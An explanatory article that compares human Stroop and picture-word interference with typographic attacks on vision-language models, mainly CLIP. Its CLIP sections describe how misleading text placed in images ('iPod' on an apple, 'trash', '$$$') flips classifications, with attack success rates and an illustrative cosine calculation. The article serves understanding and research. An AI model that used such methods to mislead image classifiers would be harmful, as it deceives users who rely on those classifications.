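# Stroop interference in people and typographic attacks on vision-language models

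## What are the Stroop effect and typographic attacks, and why are they compared?

The Stroop effect is people's tendency to respond more slowly and make more errors when they name the ink colour of a word that names another colour. It is named after the psychologist J. Ridley Stroop, who described it in 1935. A typographic attack is misleading text that someone places in an image to make a vision-language model misidentify what the image shows. Vision-language models are artificial intelligence systems that learn from images and text together and can then match images with words or describe them. Researchers have compared the two since 2021 because, in both, a written word interferes with identifying something else in plain view.

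In a Stroop task, a person sees the word RED printed in blue ink and has to name the ink color. People usually answer "blue", but they take longer than they would to name the color of a blue square, and they occasionally say "red". In one typographic attack, someone tapes a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple and photographs the apple. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI announced in January 2021, receives the photograph and a list of candidate labels, including "Granny Smith" (the variety of apple) and "iPod", and ranks "iPod" highest. Gizmodo reported at the time that CLIP's confidence was higher with the misleading paper than without it.

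The two tasks don't match exactly, because one asks about a colour and the other about an object. The nearest human counterpart of the apple example is picture-word interference, in which people are slower and make more errors when they name or categorise a picture that carries a conflicting written word. Several groups have also tested models on the Stroop task itself, by showing them an image of the word RED in blue ink and asking for the colour.

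### The task that people do

Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, had 100 students name the ink colours of printed colour words and compared their times with those for naming the colours of solid squares. The instructions were clear that the word "red" printed in blue ink was to be called "blue". The mean time to name 100 colours rose from 63.3 seconds for the squares to 110.3 seconds for the conflicting words. The students were told to correct their mistakes and left few uncorrected.

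Later versions of the task sort the trials into three kinds. Hershman, Keha and colleagues (2026), in *Irrelevant Task Difficulty Modulates the Emergence of Task Conflict*, give the usual definitions:

- On a congruent trial the word agrees with the ink (BLUE in blue).
- On an incongruent trial it conflicts with the ink (RED in blue).
- On a neutral trial the stimulus has no bearing on the colour: an unrelated word such as TABLE, a string of letters, or a plain patch.

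People are typically slowest on incongruent trials and fastest on congruent ones, with neutral trials in between. The slowdown from conflict is robust, but the speedup from agreement is small and fragile. The difference in speed or accuracy between congruent and incongruent trials is called the congruency effect. When a person answers "red" to RED printed in blue, *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* calls this an intrusion error, because the person gave the written word instead of the ink color.

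The same conditions can be applied to pictures. An apple labelled "apple" is congruent, one labelled "iPod" is incongruent, and one with a blank sheet of paper on it could serve as neutral. The neutral case matters for models because, without it, an experimenter cannot tell whether a model names colours or objects badly in general or only when a word interferes.

### How CLIP arrives at a label

CLIP is a contrastive model, meaning it scores how well each candidate text fits an image but doesn't write text. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Training on about 400 million image-text pairs from the internet moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short text for each candidate label, such as "A photo of a Granny Smith",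 and the model compares the image with every text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, gives "A photo of a ..." as the default wording.

The comparison is a cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, write it for an image I and a candidate text T as

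s(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

where f(I) is the image embedding, g(T) the text embedding, and the bars stand for length. A value near 1 means that the two point in almost the same direction. To get percentages, CLIP multiplies each cosine by 100 and applies the softmax function, which *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) spells out: raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the sum over all candidates. The resulting shares add up to 100%. Softmax never changes which label wins, but it stretches small differences enormously.

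Here is the apple with invented cosines and three candidate labels.

| Candidate label | Cosine, apple alone | Share | Cosine, apple with "iPod" sign | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granny Smith | 0.29 | 99.9% | 0.27 | 4.7% |
| iPod | 0.22 | 0.1% | 0.30 | 95.3% |
| pizza | 0.19 | under 0.01% | 0.19 | under 0.01% |

The sign raises the cosine for "iPod" by 0.08 and lowers the one for "Granny Smith" by only 0.02. Together, these changes are enough to switch the model's answer from a near-certain "Granny Smith" to a near-certain "iPod". Differences of this size are realistic. In *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning package AutoGluon, the same kind of photograph without the sign gives "Granny Smith" a share of 0.9985 and "iPod" 0.0013. With the factor of 100, that ratio requires a cosine gap of just under 0.07.

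Even when CLIP assigns "iPod" a 95% probability, its embedding can still contain information about the apple. In the invented example, "Granny Smith" still scores far above "pizza" after the sign is added. Also, CLIP can only rank the texts on its list, so it cannot choose "an apple with a sign that reads iPod" unless that description is listed, however well it would fit.

CLIP also doesn't take instructions in the ordinary sense. Researchers can ask it about the ink instead of the word only by changing the candidate texts. Teker and colleagues use one set of texts like "The text says red" and "The text says blue", and another like "The text is written in red color". Changing the texts this way may not amount to asking a different question, and that affects how to interpret CLIP's errors.

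### Generative models

Most people who use a vision-language model today use a generative model, which takes an image and a question and writes an answer. An image encoder, often from the same family as CLIP's, converts the picture into embeddings. A language model processes these together with the question and generates a reply piece by piece. The user can therefore state explicitly which cue to report. The model has no fixed list of answers to choose from and can mention both cues, as in one reply that Teker and colleagues quote, "The word BLUE is written in red". Because such replies are harder to score, they sort replies into those that name only the ink, only the word, both, or neither. Their six generative models, all open and less capable than the current leading models, mostly named the word on incongruent images.

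### Where the comparison comes from

OpenAI's researchers arrived at typographic attacks by studying single artificial neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in CLIP's image encoder and found many that respond to one concept in several forms. OpenAI's accompanying post, *multimodal neurons*, describes a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to an image of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character. If a written word can activate the same neuron as the thing it names, then perhaps putting the word in an image can make the model respond as if the thing were there. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP and first noticed that it was learning to read, proposed research into attacks of this kind.

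Goh and colleagues first put wrong handwritten labels on several common objects and checked how CLIP classified photographs of them. The labels often changed the classification. Because this sample was too small to estimate a success rate, they then automated the test on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into object classes. CLIP classified 74.2% of these correctly before the text was added. They overlaid the attack text at the same eight positions on each photograph, in a consistent style of type, and counted a success when the target class became the top answer. An image that CLIP had already placed in the target class did not count.

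| Text added | Class the attack aims for | Pixels changed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks reached 97%. In one illustration, the model's top class for a photograph of a chihuahua is "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With "pizza" written across the photograph, "pizza" gets 83.7% and "Chihuahua" falls to 1.5%. The model's low initial confidence in "Chihuahua" presumably made the attack easier. The model also classifies a meerkat covered in the word "iPod" as an iPod, at 95.5%.

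Three of the four texts in the table are neither the name of the class they lead to nor part of it. Dollar signs lead to "piggy bank" because a unit that responds to piggy banks also responds to "$", "price" and "cheap", so the attack relies on association rather than matching spelling.

These rates are for words chosen for their strength, not for average words. Goh and colleagues found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking through CLIP's neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to particular text, and they found others, including "shark" and "pizza", by searching the ImageNet class names for short ones that made effective attacks. Even among these words, the rates range from 36.4% to 95.4%, which suggests that an arbitrary word would often have a lower success rate. The rates are for a linear probe, a simple classifier that the researchers train on CLIP's image features, without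 candidate texts. The error therefore doesn't depend on matching pictures with captions at the last step, because the word already affects the image features.

At the end of the paper, Goh and colleagues write that the model's response is "reminiscent of the Stroop effect", which claims a resemblance but not a shared mechanism. They then ran a Stroop test in which CLIP had to classify colour words in conflicting inks by ink colour, and found a very high error rate. They explain that CLIP, unlike a person, cannot slow down to compensate for a harder task. It does the same amount of computation for every image, whether or not the word matches the ink, and gives the highest-scoring option as its answer. A person can take a fraction of a second longer to hold back the wrong word, but in CLIP the difficulty can show up only in the answer.

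This is a good reason not to treat a high error rate in a model and a low one in people as proof that the underlying conflicts differ. It applies less to generative models, because some of them can write out intermediate reasoning before answering and so use more computation on a hard image.

In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) repeated the Stroop test on CLIP at a much larger scale, with 11 colour names in conflicting inks and varied fonts, sizes and positions. On a white background, CLIP picked the ink colour for 16.7% of the images and the written colour for 81.1%. They also tested CLIP on plain coloured shapes on coloured backgrounds, which are close to Stroop's squares. When neither colour was black, white or grey, CLIP named the shape's colour correctly 83% of the time and, with the candidate texts reworded, the background's colour 81% of the time.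 CLIP can thus pick out a colour and attach it to the right part of an image, but it mostly fails to report the ink colour of a word that names another colour.

Rewording the candidate texts barely helped the model identify the ink colour of a written word. Arias and colleagues tried five sets of texts on colour words over coloured backgrounds, including Goh and colleagues' wording ("My favorite word, written in the color" followed by a colour). The model chose the ink colour at most 2.35% of the time with any set.

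### Two explanations of the same error

One explanation for why the word wins is interference. On this account, the question directs processing towards the ink or the apple, and the model has the information it needs, but the word affects the computation so strongly that it prevails anyway. This is also the standard account of the human effect, except that people usually recover. Adults have had far more practice reading words than naming ink colours and, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts it, "the practiced pathway answers first". Children who cannot yet read show little interference, and it grows as their reading becomes automatic. CLIP's training on captions is a plausible counterpart to that practice, since captions often repeat the writing in a picture.

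The other explanation is that the model fails to identify the authoritative cue, the source of information (word, colour or object) that should decide the answer. Stroop told his students to respond to the ink colour, but nobody told CLIP to classify the fruit rather than the text on the paper. Text is very often the best evidence of what something is. For example, the label on a jar is a better guide to the contents than the look of the powder inside. A model that gives weight to labels will be right about jars and wrong about the apple. On this explanation, the model gets the apple wrong because it uses the wrong cue, without any conflict between a correct response and a stronger one.

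An experiment's wording can leave it unclear which question a model is answering, even when the experimenters believe they have settled this. Teker and colleagues asked most of their generative models "What color is the word in this image?" They describe the question as deliberately underspecified, because it could mean the ink or the colour that the word names, yet they score the ink colour as correct. If a model answers "red" to RED in blue ink, the word may have overridden the ink colour, or the model may equally have taken the question to be about the colour the word names.

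The two explanations can be tested by changing the word or the question. If interference causes the errors, weakening the word should reduce them, for instance by printing it more faintly or replacing it with letters that spell nothing, while a clearer question should help little as long as the word is legible. If the model instead lacks a rule about which cue to use, a clear question should remove most of the errors even if the word is left unchanged.

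Both explanations could be partly true. A word that dominates the image embedding might determine the answer whenever the question could be taken to ask about the word, and a precise instruction might then restore many of the correct answers but not all. How much each explanation accounts for could also differ between kinds of model. The two are hard to distinguish in CLIP, where the wording of the candidate texts is the only instruction. Generative models allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can hold the image fixed and change only the instruction.

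## How much do conflicting words slow people, and how often do they mislead them?

Conflicting words slow people a lot but lead to few wrong answers, though the balance depends on how an experiment treats mistakes. People who hurry make more mistakes than people who take the time to check each answer. Stroop's students had to correct their errors while the stopwatch ran, so those errors appear in his data mostly as extra time. Later experimenters timed each response separately and counted the errors.

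### Stroop's three experiments

Stroop used five colours (red, blue, green, brown and purple) and printed 100 colour words on each sheet, in ten rows of ten. No word appeared in its own colour, and each appeared equally often in the other four inks, so a student who read the words instead of naming the inks would have been wrong every time. Each student worked aloud through two versions of each sheet, in an order that spread practice and fatigue evenly over the conditions.

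In the first experiment, 70 students read the words aloud and ignored the ink, and Stroop compared their times with those for the same words in black. In the second, the colour-naming experiment, he compared the times for naming the words' ink colours with those for naming the colours of solid squares. MacLeod (1991), in *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, reports repeating both experiments with very similar results.

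| Task (100 items) | People | Seconds without conflict | Seconds with conflict | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading words, Stroop | 70 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 5.6% |
| Reading words, MacLeod | 50 | 41.2 | 41.6 | 1.0% |
| Naming inks, Stroop | 100 | 63.3 | 110.3 | 74% |
| Naming inks, MacLeod | 40 | 59.8 | 102.3 | 71% |

Stroop regarded the 2.3-second difference in reading as unreliable. It was 3.64 times its "probable error", a measure of chance variation used at the time. That is about 2.5 standard errors, which a psychologist today would probably call significant. MacLeod's difference of 0.4 seconds was not significant, so conflicting ink colors slow reading slightly at most.

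Stroop used the same sheets of conflicting words in both experiments and changed only the instruction. The mismatch between word and ink slowed people by almost half a second per item when they were told to name the ink color, but not when they were told to read the word. By Stroop's calculation, 99% of the group took longer to name the ink colors of the conflicting words than the average time for naming the colors of squares.

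Students left few errors uncorrected under this procedure. On the conflicting words, 59 of the 100 students left an average of 2.6 errors uncorrected out of 200 responses each, or about 0.8% of all responses in that condition. On the squares, 32 students left an average of 1.2, or about 0.2%. Stroop added a time penalty for each uncorrected error, but the penalties account for only 1.6 of the 110.3 seconds. These counts exclude errors that students corrected, so the true error rate on the conflicting words is at least 0.8%.

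The third experiment tested whether practice would remove the interference. Thirty-two other students named the ink colours of 200 conflicting words a day for eight days, and their average time for 50 words fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds. MacLeod cautions that some of this could be general improvement, because Stroop did not time plain colours every day. But Stroop did time them before and after the eight days, and that time fell by only 4.0 seconds, or 13.9%, which implies a drop from about 29 seconds to 25. Practice therefore reduced the extra time due to the words from roughly 21 seconds to 8.

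Eight days of practice at naming ink colours also made the students slower at reading. Before the practice they read 50 colour words in conflicting ink in 19.4 seconds, and afterwards they needed 34.8. The practice had made the ink hard to ignore, so it interfered with reading the words, which psychologists now call the reverse Stroop effect. The effect had almost gone a day later, when the time was 22.0 seconds. Stroop concluded that people revive an old habit more easily than they strengthen a new one against it.

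### Times and errors on single trials

Most experimenters now show words singly and time each response. The delay per item is then usually well below the half-second Stroop found. In an experiment by Dalrymple-Alford (1972) that MacLeod describes, conflicting colour words slowed colour naming by 131 milliseconds compared with unrelated words, and congruent ones sped it up by 63. When the comparison was with a row of Xs instead, the slowdown was 65 milliseconds larger and the speedup disappeared. Unrelated words evidently slow people too, so any figure for interference depends on what the experimenter counts as neutral.

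Lists slow people more for at least two reasons. The time for a list includes time spent correcting mistakes, and difficulties carry over from one item to the next. Someone who has just held back the word "green" finds it harder to name the next ink if it is green.

The amount of interference also depends on how people answer. Redding and Gerjets (1977), also in MacLeod's review, found 177 milliseconds of interference when people spoke the colour and 98 when they pressed a key. Interference is weaker with key presses but rarely disappears, so competition between two spoken words can explain only part of the effect.

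In *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences*, Naber, Vedder and colleagues (2016) showed 23 Dutch speakers 216 incongruent, 216 congruent and 216 neutral words in random order. Participants had one second to report the ink colour by pressing one of three arrow keys. On incongruent trials, correct responses took 520 milliseconds and accuracy was 87%, compared with 505 milliseconds and 90% on neutral trials.

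The participants got 13% of incongruent trials wrong and 10% of neutral trials wrong, so the conflict added only about three errors per hundred trials. This difference was statistically reliable, although with 23 people its exact size is uncertain. The short time limit and the need to remember which key stood for which colour probably caused many of the other errors. The 13% can also include errors other than intrusions (reporting the word), because with three keys a person looking at RED in blue ink can press the key for green.

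People given about a second to name the ink colour usually succeed, and a conflicting word raises the number of errors by a few per cent.

### Which words interfere, and with whom

Klein (1964), which MacLeod treats as the classic study of the question, showed that the amount of interference depends heavily on the word. Naming plain patches of red, green, yellow and blue ink took about 44 seconds per card. Different groups then named the same inks printed as different kinds of word.

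| Words on the card | Examples | Extra seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names of the four inks | red, green | 37.5 |
| Names of other colours | tan, purple | 18 |
| Words related to the colours | lemon, sky | 15.5 |
| Common unrelated words | put, friend | 12 |
| Rare words | helot, abjure | 7.5 |
| Unpronounceable strings | hjh, evgjc | 5 |

The words become less connected with colour down the table, and after the first row they also stop being possible answers. The second change matters a great deal, because "tan" is as much a colour name as "red" but caused only half as much interference. Some of Klein's words were poor choices. As MacLeod notes, "grass" begins with the same letters as "green", and shared first letters affect colour naming on their own. But Proctor (1978) controlled for how common the words were and how strongly people associate them with colour, and still found 24 to 30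 milliseconds more interference from words that named one of the inks in use.

In the apple example, "iPod" was both the word on the paper and one of CLIP's candidate labels. By analogy with Klein's first row, a word should interfere most when it is also one of the possible labels.

Interference also depends on how well a person reads, rising as children learn to read and falling as they become more fluent. Schiller (1966) found very little in first-grade children, the most in the second and third grades, and less after that. Comalli, Wapner and Werner (1962) tested people from 7 to 80 and found that interference declined into adulthood and rose again in old age; MacLeod puts the turning point at about 60. Ehri and Wilce (1979) found a similar rise and fall when they taught first- and second-graders a set of words and then printed the words on pictures. Interference rose while the children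 were learning to read the words. Once they knew them, more training made their reading faster but reduced the interference.

When bilingual people name ink colors in one language while the words are printed in the other, they typically show about 75% of the interference that they show when both are in the same language. For example, "rouge" printed in blue ink interferes with saying "blue" for an English speaker who also knows French. Much of the interference must therefore come from the word's meaning. Words in a person's stronger language also interfere more than words in their weaker one.

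MacLeod and Dunbar (1988) removed reading from the task. They taught people to call four unfamiliar shapes "green", "pink", "orange" and "blue", and then showed the shapes in conflicting colours. After a little practice, the colour interfered with naming the shape. After a moderate amount, each interfered with naming the other, and after extensive practice, only the shape's name interfered with naming the colour. The shapes never became faster to name than the colours, so speed alone can't account for this reversal.

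This is fairly strong evidence that the advantage of words comes from training and is not specific to text. In the same experiment, though, a short period of training was not enough to override the original habit.

### Conflicting words on pictures

Experimenters can vary the relation between the word and the correct answer much more freely with pictures than with ink colours, because a picture can show almost anything, while colour naming allows only a handful of answers. The basic asymmetry is the same as with ink colours. According to MacLeod, Rosinski, Golinkoff and Kukish (1975) found that conflicting words interfered substantially with naming pictures, while conflicting pictures had only small effects on reading words.

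*Picture-word interference in language production studies* (Bürki and Madec, 2023) distinguishes two components of the slowdown. General interference means that people name a picture more slowly when any other word is written on it than when a line of Xs is. Semantic interference is the further slowdown when the word belongs to the same category as the object. For example, people name a picture of an apple more slowly with "banana" written on it than with "chair". A word that resembles the object's name in sound or spelling speeds people up compared with an unrelated word.

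Rosinski (1977) and Lupker (1979) were the first to show that a word's meaning affects how much it interferes. Rosinski found that words from the same category as the object interfered more than unrelated words or meaningless three-letter strings. Lupker confirmed this, but found that words merely associated with the object, such as "cheese" on a picture of a mouse, interfered no more than unrelated ones. It also made no difference whether the word was a typical member of its category. A plausible explanation is that a word interferes more when it names an alternative to the object, which "cheese" does not do for a mouse. If so, "pear" written on an apple should slow people more than "iPod" does.

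Glaser and Düngelhoff (1984) measured how much a word slows or speeds picture naming. Compared with a row of Xs, the name of another member of the same category slowed naming by 131 milliseconds, and the picture's own name sped it up by 44. They also varied when the word appeared, from 400 milliseconds before the picture to 400 after it. Both effects occurred when the word appeared within 100 milliseconds of the picture. When it appeared more than 100 milliseconds before the picture, a correct word still helped considerably, but a wrong one slowed naming only a little.

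Changing when the picture appeared did not affect reading. Even a picture shown 400 milliseconds before the word did not interfere with reading it. If the faster response simply blocked the slower one, a long enough head start should have let the picture interfere. Glaser and Glaser (1982) found the same pattern with colours and words.

Bürki and Madec explain that a distracting word matters only if the information it activates is available while the person is preparing the picture's name. If the word comes too early, the activation has faded by then, and if it comes too late, the person is already too far along in producing the name. They point out that researchers often assume this but have seldom tested it directly. In their own experiment, they reproduced general interference, semantic interference and the benefit of similar sound, and found that both kinds of interference were larger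 on slower responses. Their results also supported the idea that the semantic and sound effects depend on timing.

Interference also depends on the task. Smith and Magee (1980) found that conflicting words interfered with naming pictures, but conflicting pictures interfered with sorting words into categories. They argued that people get from a picture to its meaning (that a dog is an animal, for example) more readily than to its name, and that the reverse was true of words.

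Words have the advantage over pictures when the task calls for a name, but this reverses when it calls for a category, so text does not simply dominate. A written label might therefore interfere much less when people judge whether an object is a fruit or a device than when they name it.

### Is picture-word interference a Stroop effect?

Lupker called the colour-word and picture-word tasks "nothing more than two sides of the same coin", and there are good grounds for this view. In both tasks, words disturb naming far more than colours or pictures disturb reading, and the effect is greatest when the word and the colour or picture appear within about 100 milliseconds of each other. Words that are possible answers in the experiment also interfere more in both. MacLeod found the patterns similar enough to review together but warned that nobody had yet established how closely the two tasks correspond.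 One test would be to give both tasks to the same people and see whether those who show a large effect on one also show it on the other.

One difference is that common words interfere less than rare ones in the picture task but not in the standard colour task. This looks like evidence for separate mechanisms. Geng and colleagues (2014), whose experiments Bürki and Madec discuss, proposed that speed could explain the difference instead, because people usually name colours faster than pictures. They found that word frequency had an effect when they changed the colour task to slow people down, but not when they changed the picture task to speed people up. This weakens the case for separate mechanisms but does not settle it, because, as Bürki and Madec observe, the design changes themselves might have produced these results, rather than speed.

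Findings on associated words are harder to reconcile. "Sky" interferes with naming ink colours more than an unrelated word does, but "cheese" interferes with naming a mouse no more than an unrelated word does. Perhaps "sky" interferes because it calls up "blue", one of the possible answers in a four-colour experiment, while "cheese" calls up nothing comparable. If so, the difference could come from the experimental materials rather than from people's mental processes.

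A more basic difference is that in the Stroop task the colour is part of the word itself, whereas in a typographic attack the word and the picture are separate things. According to *The primed Stroop is not a Stroop task*, by Curtis, De Wit and Kinoshita, a main reason Stroop interference is so robust is that word and colour form a single stimulus. Older results reviewed by MacLeod are consistent with this. Kahneman and Henik (1981) found 202 milliseconds of interference when the word and colour were in the same attended place and 50 when the word was next to it. Gatti and Egeth (1978) found that interference fell from 90 to 40 milliseconds as the word moved from one to five degrees of visual angle away from the colour patch.

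Whichever side of the dispute is correct, the size of picture-word interference can't be estimated from experiments on coloured words, because people can't look at the ink of the word RED without also looking at the word, whereas they can look past a piece of paper to the fruit behind it.

### When people give the word

People make more errors when they have too little time, and *The forced-response method* (Lee, Sellers and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to control that time exactly. In its flanker task, a person reports the direction of a middle arrow while the arrows on either side point the same way or the opposite way. Two rectangles on the screen fill up over two seconds, and the person must press a key the moment they are full. The arrows appear at an unpredictable point in the last second, so the person knows when to respond but not how long the arrows will be visible before then.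 The method measures accuracy at each viewing time.

Lee and colleagues tested 126 people on 480 trials each to trace how interference from the outer arrows changes over time. Experimental changes that affect ordinary response times also affected accuracy under their forced-response method, which suggests that forcing the response doesn't turn the task into a different one.

The same reasoning should apply to colour words. If the word brings an answer to mind before the ink does, people will tend to say the word if they have to answer right then, and name the ink colour if they can wait a little longer. The usual error rate of a few per cent would then be low partly because people are free to wait. But Lee and colleagues tested arrows, with only two possible answers and nothing to read, so their accuracy figures can't be used as error rates for the Stroop task.

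They also cite Haith and colleagues (2016), who found that people forced to answer early could be accurate with much less time than they normally took. People evidently don't respond the instant they have an answer. Some of the response time in an ordinary experiment may be a safety margin, which is another reason a slowdown in milliseconds doesn't translate directly into a number of avoided errors.

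People can also make errors when they have plenty of time, because they stop following the instruction to name the ink colour. Lists of mostly congruent trials encourage this. If the word RED is nearly always in red ink, reading it nearly always gives the right answer, so nothing alerts people that they have stopped looking at the ink. The experimenter can't tell either, because, as Naber and colleagues note, a correct response on a congruent trial may come from the word or from the colour.

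In an experiment that MacLeod describes, Lowe and Mitterer (1982) had people name the colour of one word while ignoring another beside it, and varied the share of congruent trials. Interference was 35 milliseconds when no trials were congruent and 66 when three-quarters were. Logan and Zbrodoff (1979) had people read words such as "above", which appeared either above or below a point, and ignore their position. People responded faster on congruent trials when 10% of trials were conflicting, but faster on conflicting trials when 90% were. They had apparently learned that the position usually contradicted the word and were using it to predict the answer.

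People thus give some weight to a cue they have been told to ignore if it turns out to be informative. But the low error rates in Logan and Zbrodoff's experiment showed that people had not simply switched to answering from that cue.

Kane and Engle (2003) proposed that some people briefly switch to reading the word. In Bürki and Madec's summary of this account, people must keep hold of the goal from one trial to the next and also resolve the competition between word and colour on each trial. When they lose hold of the goal, which psychologists call goal neglect, they answer with the word or notice the mistake and correct it. The corrected cases appear as a small number of very slow responses to conflicting words. Resolving the competition slows people on conflicting trials generally, so the two processes can affect response times differently. The balance between them may depend on how many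 trials are congruent.

The people most prone to such lapses seem to be those with lower working memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind despite distraction. *Goal-neglect links Stroop interference with working memory capacity* presents evidence that the two are related mainly because people differ in how well they keep the goal active. Reminders of the goal during the task remove the link between working memory capacity and Stroop errors. An instruction can therefore prevent some human errors without making the word less distracting, although the people it helps understood the task from the start and only needed reminding.

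## How do people give the right answer after reading the wrong word?

People can read "red" and still answer "blue" because the instruction to name the ink gives the colour an advantage over the word. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, showed how this could work with a small artificial neural network that learns to read colour words and name colours. Textbooks still teach this model. For example, LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* uses it to introduce cognitive control, the ability to keep to a goal by favouring relevant information over a stronger habitual response.

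Cohen and colleagues proposed that reading words, naming colours and naming shapes all work in the same way but differ in strength, which builds up gradually with practice. By 1990, experimental results had counted against two simpler explanations. One was that words interfere only because people read faster than they name colours, but giving the colour a head start doesn't make it interfere with reading. The other was that reading is automatic, meaning that it needs no attention, while colour naming does need it. But by the usual test of which task disrupts the other, colour naming also looked automatic when it competed with the newly learned shape names in MacLeod and Dunbar's experiment.

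### Two pathways and an instruction

The network has one pathway for colours and one for words. Each has two input units, for red and green, and two intermediate units. Both pathways lead to the same two output units, which stand for saying "red" and saying "green". Two further units stand for the instructions "name the colour" and "read the word". When the task is to name the colour and the stimulus is GREEN in red ink, a trial goes like this:

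1. The colour-naming instruction unit comes on and makes the intermediate units in the colour pathway responsive. Those in the word pathway stay sluggish.
2. The stimulus activates the red unit in the colour pathway and the green unit in the word pathway.
3. Activation spreads along both pathways a little at each time step, and more of it gets through the colour pathway.
4. For each possible answer, a counter adds up how far its output unit is ahead of the other one, plus some random noise.
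5. The first counter to reach a fixed total decides the answer. The number of steps it needed stands for the response time.

Each unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the strength of the connection and adds up the results. It averages this sum with its recent past, so that activation builds up gradually, and then passes the average x through the logistic function:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

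The curve is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1. It is steepest at x = 0 and nearly flat far from there. Every intermediate unit has a built-in input of about −4, which puts it on the flat part, where a stimulus has little effect. The instruction unit adds enough input to the units in its own pathway to bring them up to 0, where a stimulus has the most effect.

The connection strengths come from training. Cohen and colleagues trained the network on reading about ten times as often as on colour naming, by presenting the word patterns in every round and each colour pattern with a probability of 0.1. They left out conflicting and congruent stimuli, so the network never learned anything about conflict as such. They also note that practice may not be the only difference between the two tasks in real life. Consistent pairings build stronger connections, and a string of letters nearly always goes with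 one word, while red also goes with heat, embarrassment and "stop".

After training, the connection from a word's input unit to its intermediate unit had a strength of 2.63, compared with 2.20 for a colour. Without help from an instruction, the word's intermediate unit receives 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 and reaches an activation of 0.20, while a colour's unit in the same position reaches only 0.14. When the instruction favours the colour, however, the colour's unit receives the full 2.20 and reaches 0.90. The word's unit is then less than a quarter as active as the colour's. Stronger connections further along the word's pathway increase its effect, but the word still only slows the answer and doesn't change it.

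### A worked example

A much cruder version, with numbers invented for illustration, keeps the main idea. The stimulus is RED in blue ink. Because people have more practice at reading words than at naming colours, the word has strength 2 and the colour strength 1. The instruction gives each a task weight, and the support for an answer is strength times weight. When a person is naming the ink, the colour has weight 1 and the word has weight 0.2. "Blue" then has support 1 × 1 = 1 and "red" has support 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so "blue" leads by 0.6. Suppose this lead is added to a running total at every step, and the person answers when the total reaches 6.

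| Stimulus | Weight on word, colour | Support from word | Support from colour | Steps | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue patch | 0.2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | blue |
| RED in blue | 0.2, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 10 | blue |
| BLUE in blue | 0.2, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 4.3 | blue |
| RED in black | 1, 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | red |
| RED in blue | 1, 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.3 | red |
| RED in blue | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | red |

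In the fourth and fifth rows, the person is told to read the word, so "red" is correct. Black ink gives no support because black is not one of the answers. Conflict adds four steps to naming the ink but only a third of a step to reading the word, and the difference comes entirely from the strengths and weights.

In the last row, where the weights are equal, the word wins. The wrong answer takes six steps, no longer than correctly naming a plain patch, so it may come without any sign of difficulty. The word wins whenever its strength times its weight is greater than the same product for the colour, which here means whenever its weight is more than half the colour's.

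The example also gives a reason why people make a few errors even when they know what to do. Random noise can overturn a lead of 0.6 more easily than a lead of 1, but it usually doesn't. Noise is more likely to cause an error when someone has to answer before the lead has built up. Human accuracy under conflict does rise with processing time, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*.

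### What the network reproduces and what it doesn't

The full network reads faster than it names colours. Conflicting words slow its colour naming considerably, while conflicting colours barely affect its reading. Congruent words speed up its colour naming, but by less than conflicting words slow it down. In the worked example this difference comes from dividing a fixed total by the size of the lead, but in the network it comes mainly from the logistic curve. The correct output unit is already near the top of that curve, so extra input raises its activation less than an equal drop in input lowers it. Researchers had often assumed that interference and the benefit of agreement needed separate mechanisms, but the network shows that one mechanism can produce both.

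Cohen and colleagues then added a third pathway for MacLeod and Dunbar's named shapes and trained it for as many trials as the human participants had completed. At first, colours interfered with the network's shape naming, but after practice the shapes interfered with its colour naming, as had happened in people. The strength of the colour pathway relative to its competitor therefore matters more than its absolute strength. To match people's speed early in training, though, they had to add a slower, indirect route representing deliberate effort.

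The network also performs a version of the picture-word interference task. Dunbar (1985) had people name pictures of five animals with words printed on them. Some of the words named one of these five animals, and others named animals that never appeared as pictures.

| Word on the picture | People (ms) | Network (converted to ms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another possible answer | 781 | 777 |
| An animal outside the answer set | 748 | 750 |
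| Control | 657 | 664 |
| The picture's own name | 634 | 628 |

The match is close partly because Cohen and colleagues fitted the model to these data. They gave the animals outside the answer set a small handicap at the output units, chose its size to improve the fit, and converted the network's steps into milliseconds with a regression on the human times. The result still shows that an instruction can favour a set of answers in the same way as it favours a pathway.

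The network does not reproduce some findings accurately. People show little interference when the word appears more than 200 milliseconds before the colour, but the network shows more, possibly because it has nothing like habituation to a word already on the screen. When shapes and colours had been practised a comparable amount, each interfered strongly with the other in people but only weakly in the network. Cohen and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the instruction between simulations, because interference is smaller when the word and colour are in separate places. This adjustment is reasonable, but it makes good fits easier to obtain.

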